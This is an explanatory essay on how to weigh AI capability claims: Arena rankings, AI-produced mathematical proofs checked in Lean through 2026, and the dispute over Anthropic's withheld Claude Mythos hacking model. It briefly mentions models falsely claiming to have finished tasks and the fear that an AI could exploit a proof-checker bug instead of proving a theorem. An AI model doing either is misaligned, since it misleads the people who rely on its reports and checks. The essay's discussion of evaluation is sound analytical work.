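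This can distort a ranking. Suppose that model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 80%, that their errors are unrelated, and that voters who judge by style choose B 56% of the time because its answers are longer. Out of 1,000 questions, only A is right on 180 and only B on 80. On the other 740, both are right or both are wrong, so voters judge by style. If voters always recognise the correct answer when only one is correct, A wins about 506 votes and leads by only 4 rating points, despite being much more accurate. If voters can never tell which answer is correct, they judge every pair by style, A wins 440 votes, and B leads by 42 rating points.

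How well voters can judge answers depends on the question. Most people can tell whether a joke is funny or whether a web page they asked for works, but few can check a legal argument or a proof. Chen and colleagues found that voters chose the stronger model as often as before during 2024, but their data end in August, and they define the stronger model as the one that wins more votes. Their finding therefore does not settle how well voters judge quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings like Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models handle long tasks with real consequences. This conclusion is too sweeping for questions whose answers voters can judge, but reasonable for the rest.

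The effect can spread beyond the ranking because developers also train models on human preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased data making up less than 1% of the total was enough to introduce a significant preference for particular formatting.

Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks such as programming and analysing documents, as well as asking people which answer they like. In October 2026 it added a ranking for alignment, meaning whether models behave as people want in real use. The ranking assesses whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A vote can miss a false claim to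 have finished, since a user who believes it may well vote for the model that made it.

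## AI and mathematics: from a false claim in 2025 to checked proofs in 2026

Voters on Arena often cannot tell which of two answers is correct, but in mathematics a computer can sometimes check. Even so, people who followed the news heard in October 2025 that AI had solved famous open problems, then within days that it had not, and during 2026 that it really had. The public argument mixed four questions: whether a proof is correct, whether it is new, who deserves the credit, and what it shows about AI in general.

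### October 2025: solutions that already existed

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature. He joked that it had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported ten such problems that were "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, called them "previously unsolved".

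Bloom objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

Weil's claim was false because the solutions were not new. Nobody in the dispute suggested that the proofs were wrong, so checking them by computer would not have exposed his mistake.

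Olson (2025) told newspaper readers, in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that GPT-5 had simply scraped its answers off the internet, and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear. The first point was roughly right, but the second doesn't follow, because an executive's careless post is little evidence of what the next model will do. The reasonable conclusion at the time was that GPT-5 could find forgotten papers, and that the episode gave no evidence it could solve open problems.

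### From rediscovery to discovery

Amateurs soon repeated the mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Problem 333. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

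That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom had listed as open. It had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Anyone who read that winter that AI had solved an open Erdős problem therefore had good reason to wait for someone to search the literature before believing it.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture limits how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Mathematicians generally believed it, but the model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows.

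OpenAI published the proof together with comments from nine leading mathematicians. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted it to a top journal, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Bloom also supported the result. OpenAI had chosen whom to ask, but they were risking their reputations on a proof anyone could read, and one of them had exposed the company's mistake in October. A non-expert could therefore reasonably believe the claim on the first day.

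Melanie Wood, another of the nine, told Scientific American that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

The disproof showed that AI can solve a famous open problem, but not how often it can do so. A second DeepMind team reported in May that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. Epoch AI, a research group, has since built a benchmark from Bloom's list to measure more rigorously how often AI succeeds.

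### The Leiden Declaration and the Astra dispute

On 2 June, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Gizmodo reported that it had more than 130 signatories at publication, and the declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,443 names. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. The signatories warned governments not to believe the hype about AI. IMA's press release *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* asked who is responsible for errors, who gets the credit, and how anyone can tell a new proof from a clever reworking of existing ones.

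Most of the declaration's questions are urgent only if AI is good at mathematics, though readers could easily have taken the warning about hype to mean that AI was bad at it. Two months later, mathematicians were arguing about these same questions.

On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra, another unreleased model. The company provided a version of each proof that a computer could check, so few people argued about correctness. OpenAI also claimed that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade, but experts soon showed that this was wrong.

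One of Astra's proofs concerned how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, it contained an argument, presented as new, that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another proof, about whether simpler structures can always approximate the algebraic structures called groups, combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small changes to the paper.

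Miller accused the company of deliberately ignoring earlier work. The missing credit was a real fault, and OpenAI could not blame it on the model, because its own staff had helped prepare the manuscripts. There is less evidence that the omission was deliberate. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge, another critic, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper and blamed the company's publicity. Neither complaint means the results were false, since a theorem can be correct and new even if its central idea belongs to someone else.

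In *Two critical updates re*, Marcus objected instead that OpenAI had given "a numerator without a denominator", because it didn't say which problems Astra had tried and failed to solve. Counting those failures could also raise the cost per solution. OpenAI put the computing needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. If Astra had succeeded as rarely as DeepMind's system, ten solutions would have taken 400 attempts. At $200 an attempt, they would have cost $80,000, or $8,000 per solution. Nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the true figure was closer to $200 or $8,000.

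Marcus also doubted that Astra was a breakthrough, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reproduced half of the results within 24 hours using Claude Fable, a model already on sale. Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that the problems were solvable. His success was a poor reason to be less impressed by AI, because it suggested that more than one company's model could do such work and that the public could already use one of them.

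### September: a dispute over credit

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give a fluid infinite speed. The company had again checked the proof by computer, which "all but guarantees its correctness", Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

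By then the news coverage was mostly about who deserved credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working privately with Alpöge on a related problem. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then used the same method to solve the full problem. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI said that about 10,000 copies of its AI, working in parallel, reached the result on 5 September.

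Neither the dates nor the shared method can settle this. OpenAI may have learned from the rumours only that a solution was possible. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that both sides used, so OpenAI's model could have found it without Buckmaster's help. The most serious allegations concern private conversations, and TNW warned readers not to treat one participant's account of them as established fact. The sensible view was to accept the theorem and reserve judgment about who deserved credit.

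### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians, so they leave out steps that seem obvious, and reviewers can miss errors. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such a proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer.

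Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The author's reputation and motives don't affect the result. Checking a proof is also much easier than discovering one. Similarly, most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

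A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but isn't. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, it is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A different mistake could make the formal statement of a hard theorem trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

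An expert can quickly spot the problem with zero, but other statements are much harder to check. The startup Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure of what it proves. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might have assumed so. OpenAI has retracted three papers from the release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

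The assumptions need checking too. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which is a statement accepted without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on.

Finally, the kernel itself may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bug discoveries that year, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an AI do this unless asked to. The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

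### The Riemann hypothesis: certified in a day

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, mathematicians can say very precisely how far the number of primes up to any point may stray from its expected value.

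Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly reported in August that Claude had only made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he believed he had found a proof of the hypothesis itself. Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) noted that Alpöge had not written a paper, only millions of lines of Lean code, and that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. The next morning, the Associated Press still used a cautious headline, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

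Caution was reasonable at that point. As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time the day before.

Later on 21 November, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check. Its users had gone through the possible faults one by one:

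- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this formal version 16 months earlier, so nobody had written it to suit Alpöge's proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines and got the same result.
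- **The reasoning.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026) published the results of his own check the same day in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, but he published his scripts so that others could repeat it, and several people had reached the same result separately. On 25 November Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

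Few members of the public could have checked Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem themselves. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a much larger one. Most people therefore still had to trust someone, but they didn't have to trust Anthropic or any single expert, because dozens of people were checking the proof and any of them could have earned recognition by reporting a fault.

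Human experts had not yet understood the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, and it takes some results from the Lean code. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. That is a fair account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less true. Experts may also come to understand the proof later. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

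### What the critics got right

| Announcement | Was the proof correct? | Was it new? | Was there a problem with credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Nobody disputed it | No | Yes, other people had solved the problems |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, similar ideas went uncredited |
| Astra's ten results, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI overstated how new | Yes, especially Miller's argument |
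| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Disputed and unresolved |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, though experts are still checking a rival human draft | Lean cannot show who had which ideas |

Critics were most often right about novelty and credit, which a proof checker can't assess because they depend on other people's work. Anyone who inferred from these criticisms that the mathematics was probably wrong would have been mistaken every time.

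The last of the four questions, what the proofs show about AI in general, is still open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

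A single success cannot decide between these views, especially as the best models still sometimes fail the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' test. But sceptics can no longer say that AI only finds old answers. The speed of the change is also evidence. The Riemann proof came 13 months after Weil's false claim. Earlier in 2026, skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

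### Two rules for readers

Readers who discounted every company claim would have been right in October 2025. They would also have been right to doubt OpenAI's statement that nobody had made progress for a decade. But they would have been wrong about the main result in May, August, September and November.

The rule works better as advice to wait, and in November waiting would have cost only a day. Suppose that just one in 1,000 announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right, and that the combined checks would accept a wrong one only once in 100,000 times. Before the checks, the chance that the proof is right is 0.1%. Afterwards it is about 99%, since

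0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99

The figures are invented, and one in 1,000 is surely too pessimistic for a serious number theorist who publishes his proof in Lean. Even so, someone could be very doubtful on 20 November and nearly certain on 21 November without being inconsistent.

The rule "follow the experts' statement" did better. Bloom was right in October 2025, as were the nine mathematicians in May and the Lean and Mathlib communities in November. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, October 2026) was also accurate in saying that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

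However, the rule requires readers to notice what a statement is about. The Leiden Declaration was mainly about how mathematicians, companies and governments should behave. So was a declaration that 25 Fields medallists signed in September, which warned that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics. Neither gives a reason to doubt a particular proof. Experts were also much better at judging finished proofs than at predicting the next one. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

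### Which claims allow this kind of check

Outsiders could check the Riemann proof without access to Claude, because the proof is separate from the system that produced it. They had also agreed beforehand that one valid proof would count as success.

A few other capability claims share these features. If someone claims that an AI can factor a certain huge number, anyone can check by multiplying the factors it gives. A working attack on a program proves that the program has a flaw, although publishing the attack may be dangerous. Claims about writing software share these features only in part. Anyone can run Carlini's compiler on a program, but a successful test covers only that program, while a proof covers every case its statement includes.

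Claims about how often a model does something, including what it tends to do, cannot be checked this way. A promise that a chatbot will not help with a crime covers every conversation it might ever have, so no file the company could publish would settle whether the promise is true. For legal advice or an essay, people may not even agree on what a correct answer is.

Lean confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but even a formal check cannot show how much of the proof came from Claude and how much from Alpöge. The proof's seventeen million lines are probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, so an AI must have written most of them. To find out who contributed the main ideas, outsiders would need to see the records of the work or test whether Claude could do something similar without Alpöge.

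## Claude Mythos: whom to believe when experts disagree and the model is withheld

Dozens of people could check the Riemann proof because Anthropic had published it. But in April 2026 the company announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at breaking into computer systems to release. Some well-known experts took the warning seriously and others called it marketing. Almost nobody could try the model to check the claim, so the public had to decide whom to believe.

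### What Anthropic claimed

To break into a computer system, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and an exploit (a working method of using that flaw). On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. One example it gave was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

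Anthropic did not plan a general release of Claude Mythos. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The public could confirm only a small part of this. Software makers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, which is good evidence that those flaws were real. The company could not describe unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Writing a different document that gives the same code is practically impossible. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company already had those details in April.

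One fixed flaw proves that Mythos can find serious vulnerabilities. But the case for withholding the model depended on Mythos being much better at this than models anyone could already use. Hashes and fixed flaws can't show that, because they don't show what an older model would have found with the same effort.

### What the experts said

Willison (2026) gave his verdict in the title of a post that day, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A day later, Carvão (2026) called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*.

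The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. "I feel that we were played", he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had made its test easier than a real attack by switching off a protective layer, that free models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models.

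His point about free models spread furthest. It came from an experiment at AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the company's chief scientist, describes how AISLE gave eight small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters most, not the model itself.

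In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport advised readers to "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent has checked them. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a few tests.

On 13 April the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked". But he also wrote, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier 2026), that the new models were more sophisticated attackers and that the people panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing. He was more dismissive in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*.

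The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own test results the same day, according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do a year earlier. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a human about 20 hours. On average, Mythos completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

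Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code for him and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, which was of low severity. In May, Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the hype "was primarily marketing", but he stressed that this was only one project and that Mythos might be much better on others.

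These experts agreed on more than the word "marketing" suggests. Fort said that the kind of results Anthropic described were real, and Stenberg wrote that AI tools in general are far better than older tools at finding flaws. But they disputed whether Mythos was much better than other AI models.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

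Novices usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't tell whether its technical premises are true. But they can often see whether one side answers the other's objections, which Goldman treats as a fallible sign of greater expertise. In April 2026, a reader who knew nothing about code could compare Anthropic's claims about Mythos with AISLE's tests. Anthropic said Mythos could search whole programs, find flaws and build exploits for them. Fort states plainly that AISLE did not test this, since it had picked out the relevant code in advance and sometimes added hints. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight small models worked out the whole problem.

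An outsider, Chase Brower, then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the fixed version of the FreeBSD code. AISLE repeated the check with six models, three times each, and published the results on 9 April. The models were right about the flawed code every time, but they wrongly reported a flaw in the fixed code in 12 of 18 runs. In a program with 3,000 pieces of code, only one of them flawed, a model that errs at that rate would flag the right one along with about 2,000 harmless ones. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw, and the best of the six models made no mistakes. Even so, recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

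Anthropic's argument also had a gap. In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) and his co-author David Lie compared the company's examples to "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample, but not how often Mythos raised a false alarm before anyone filtered its findings. On their own, then, neither AISLE's arguments nor Anthropic's settled whether cheap models could replace Mythos.

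### When agreement counts

A reader might have counted the critics instead. Goldman warns that this can mislead, and shows why with a calculation. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y mean that two experts assert it. To update the odds that H is true after hearing both, a novice should multiply them by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

Suppose the first fraction is 3, meaning X is three times as likely to assert H if H is true as if it is false. A novice who began at even odds should be 75% sure of H after hearing X. If the second fraction is also 3, Y's agreement should raise that to 90%. But if Y simply repeats whatever X asserts, Y is as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one. The second fraction is then 1, and the novice should stay at 75%, however many other people also repeat X.

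Newport listed four findings by critics of Mythos as if they were separate. One was Fort's, from the AISLE experiment. Another came from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who was describing the same experiment, as a reader pointed out under Newport's article. A third was Schneier's opinion that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws, and his blog post had also cited AISLE. Only the fourth, an objection to the Firefox browser test, clearly had another origin. Repeated claims on Anthropic's side should also count for less, since Schneier complained that many reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically.

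Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that an opinion can add evidence even if it depends on someone else's. For example, an expert who repeats a claim may have checked the reasoning first. Schneier knows far more about security than most people who shared AISLE's post, so his endorsement deserved some extra weight, though less than if he had repeated the experiment.

### Credentials, interests and track records

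Credentials would not have helped much, because both sides had them. Schneier is among the best-known writers on computer security, Stenberg knows curl better than almost anyone, and Fort, according to AISLE, had held research roles at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, credits AISI with "a growing reputation for independence and technical capability". AISI differed from the critics that April because it had tested Mythos, while they were judging Anthropic's published examples or AISLE's work on them.

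Interests were easier for an outsider to judge. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of papers funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Anthropic gains if people believe its models are powerful. AISLE gains if they believe that a good system with cheap models works as well, because it sells such a system. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later advertised AISLE's system as a match for Mythos at discovering unknown flaws, and The Next Web described a product AISLE launched in June as an offer to organisations that could not get Mythos.

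Neither company's interest proves it wrong, but a reader who discounted one company's claims because of its interest should have discounted the other's too. AISI sells nothing, but it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Stenberg had no competing product and got his scan for free.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will occur in a given city, but everyone there can see whether the prediction was right. In April, there was little evidence of this kind about Mythos. Newport noted that Anthropic had already announced more than 500 serious flaws found by Opus 4.6, and took this as a sign that Mythos was nothing new. The same announcement could count in Anthropic's favour if software makers had confirmed those flaws.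 A commenter on Schneier and Lie's essay recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had also called a model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release. That is a reason to doubt such warnings in general, though it involved a different company and a far weaker model.

Anthropic published the hashes and promised a public report within 90 days. This made its record easier to check later, but for a reader in April it was mostly a reason to wait.

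By the middle of that month, the five kinds of evidence together suggested that Mythos was probably a real advance in carrying out attacks, since a capable tester with no product to sell had measured one. It was unknown whether Mythos was much better than other models at finding flaws. Nobody had shown that it could defeat a well-defended network, so the fear that any criminal could soon use it to shut down a power grid went beyond the evidence.

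Most people would not have done this much work, and some philosophers doubt that it helps. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that novices who judge experts by signs of reliability won't consistently arrive at better-justified beliefs. The Mythos case gives this doubt some support. Readers could see why AISI's test counted for more than Schneier's opinion only if they understood the difference between finding a flaw and carrying out an attack, which is already a small step towards expertise.

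### How people react when experts disagree

The psychologists Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman argued in *The Public's Bounded Understanding of Science* (2014) that nobody can master more than a small part of science, so people who cannot work out what is true have to ask whom to believe. That judgment takes a different kind of knowledge. Someone who can't read code may still know how a company makes money, or what it means for a tester to be independent.

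Disagreement between experts makes it harder to decide whom to believe when people see it without its context. In an experiment by Derek Koehler (2016), participants learned how many economists took each side on various questions. Also reading a comment from one economist on each side made participants worse at telling near-consensus from division. News reports that set Anthropic's warning against one critic's "PR play" also presented one voice from each side, but without the count. Readers could easily have missed that the critic agreed with much of the warning.

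Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on how people respond to uncertainty in science. Reports of disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects, such as making people believe the research less, while stated margins of error had neutral or positive effects. In an American survey by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), people who felt they knew a topic well tended to blame disagreement on experts' financial or ideological bias, while more educated people were more likely to blame the difficulty of the subject. Both explanations were partly right in the Mythos dispute, but the experts also disagreed because they were often answering different questions.

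### Is a warning just advertising?

The commonest reason for dismissing Anthropic's claim was that a frightening announcement is good publicity. The argument is sound up to a point. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that a model is dangerous or not. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the publicity is worth having either way. After hearing the warning, the reader should think the chance of real danger is

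0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%

An independent tester might report danger 90% of the time when it is real and only 10% of the time when it isn't. If the reader hears from the tester instead of the company, the chance rises to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

This supports Newport's advice to give company claims little weight, but not the further conclusion that the danger is invented. If the company would issue the warning just as often whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 50%. To go lower, the reader would need a reason to think that companies warn more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones. Newport's suggestion that Mythos might just be a tuned version of Opus 4.6 therefore needed evidence of its own. He offered some, including a test on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 66.6%, a gain he considered merely solid.

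How often a company would issue a false warning depends on what the warning costs it. Anthropic gave up the income a general release could have earned, and warnings can also put off customers. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) points out that by the 1930s airlines were keeping mountains and night flights out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. She argues that Anthropic's constant talk of safety makes the whole AI industry seem unsafe. Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied to such criticism that people dislike AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, not because he talks about risks.

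A warning may also have legal consequences for the company. Fort writes that a US government directive later suspended access to Mythos for people who were not US nationals, though he mentions this while promoting a rival product. If consequences like these made a company issue false warnings only 20% of the time instead of 60%, its warning would raise the probability that the danger is real from 50% to about 82%.

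On the other hand, Anthropic's warnings don't do equal harm with every audience. Gioino thinks they impress engineers, investors and corporate buyers, who see them as a sign of diligence. OpenAI also announced soon afterwards that it had a model too dangerous for general release, which suggests that such announcements don't only do harm. Anthropic may also have held Mythos back because it lacked the computing power to offer a larger model to everyone. It had tightened usage limits in March because of high demand, but there is no direct evidence that a computing shortage influenced the decision.

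Nobody outside the company can reliably quantify these motives. Readers didn't need to once other people had tested the model, since an announcement can be true even if it is also excellent publicity.

### What later tests showed

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in building exploits, so Marcus had been wrong to call it incremental in this respect.

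The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise supports Anthropic less strongly than it appears to, because Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thought the clearest advantages of Mythos were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. These matter because people have to check whatever a model reports.

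Part of the dispute came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some people who wrote that GPT-5.5 was just as good were relying on tests of the early version, and they were roughly right about that version. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

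Two people could both cite AISI's results accurately and still disagree about whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos. In April, AISI reported that an earlier version of Mythos completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also managed 3 of 10, while the newer version of Mythos managed 6. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain that gap. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

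Stenberg's scan of curl remains the sceptics' best evidence on finding flaws. Its main weakness is that other AI tools had already examined curl and prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the flaws that were easy to find were gone. According to the report he received from Mythos, new discoveries in the most heavily tested parts were unlikely.

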